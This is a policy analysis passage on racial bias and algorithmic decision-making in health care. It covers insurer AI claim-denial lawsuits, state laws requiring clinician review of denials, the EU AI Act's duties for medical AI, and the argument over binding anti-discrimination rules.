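Insurers use algorithms to decide whether to pay for treatment. The Section 1557 rule bars the insurers it covers from refusing a claim because of race, but they may still refuse care they judge medically unnecessary.

The main lawsuits allege wrongdoing other than racial discrimination. Families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023 over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need nursing care after leaving hospital. They allege that the company relied on it to cut off payment against doctors' advice. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let their contract claims proceed and dismissed most of the others. Humana faces a similar suit over the same tool, and Cigna faces one over software that allegedly let its doctors reject claims in batches without opening the patients' files.

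Some states now require insurers to have a person make the decision to refuse care. Under a California law in force since January 2025, only a doctor or another qualified clinician may refuse care as medically unnecessary, and an insurer's software must not discriminate "directly or indirectly". Arizona, Maryland and Texas passed related laws in 2025.

Human review can make a large difference to whether treatment is approved. Medicare is testing AI-assisted approval of treatments in six states, and pays the companies involved partly from the savings on refused care. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the share rose to 84% after clinician review. Clinicians therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not.

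There is little evidence on race. The Texas figures don't separate Black and White patients, and a higher refusal rate for one group wouldn't prove bias without information on how well justified the requests were. Differences in how often patients appeal successfully could also create a gap, even if the software made mistakes at the same rate for both groups. Suppose it wrongly refuses 10% of requests from each group, and half of the wrongly refused White patients but only a quarter of the wrongly refused Black patients appeal successfully. The final rates of wrongful refusal would be 5% for White patients and 7.5% for Black patients.

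### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most duties on developers. It classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside body's approval, or if it sorts emergency patients by urgency. Developers of these systems must check their training data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. The Act also lets developers process data on race to detect bias, under strict conditions, but this is of little use in a country like Denmark, which may have no such data. The original deadlines for these duties were August 2026 for emergency triage and August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the original dates may no longer apply.

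### The argument over binding rules

The best argument for binding rules is the poor record of voluntary guidance. Twelve years after the FDA issued advice on skin colour, most manufacturers still weren't documenting that they followed it. Patients can't apply the pressure themselves, because those whom a score fails to flag rarely find out. The National Health Law Program (NHeLP), an advocacy group, argues that discriminatory effects in health care will be harder to identify and remedy without disparate impact rules. This is particularly true of algorithms, because their bias is rarely intended.

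Opponents argue that rules slow down useful tools and produce paperwork that nobody reads. HHS estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). But that figure covers the whole rule, including many criteria unrelated to AI, so it gives little indication of what the model cards cost. The EHR Association, which represents health record companies, expects several of the changes to help developers and the clinicians who use their software.

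Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* reports that Michael Lipnick and other researchers welcomed the FDA's draft guidelines for stricter testing as a great step forward but warned of several unintended consequences. Larger trials could plausibly raise the price of a cheap device that poor clinics depend on.

HHS's concern about racial balancing deserves more attention than its critics tend to give it. A hospital afraid of a lawsuit might flag equal shares of each group because that is the easiest figure to check. In the earlier example of 500 places in a care programme, equal shares meant reaching fewer of the patients who would fall ill. This concern applies to using selection rates as the legal test. A rule that required hospitals to compare missed cases and calibration would not reward them for flagging equal shares. It would also have applied to the cost-based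 score, which the current duty to look for race inputs does not cover.
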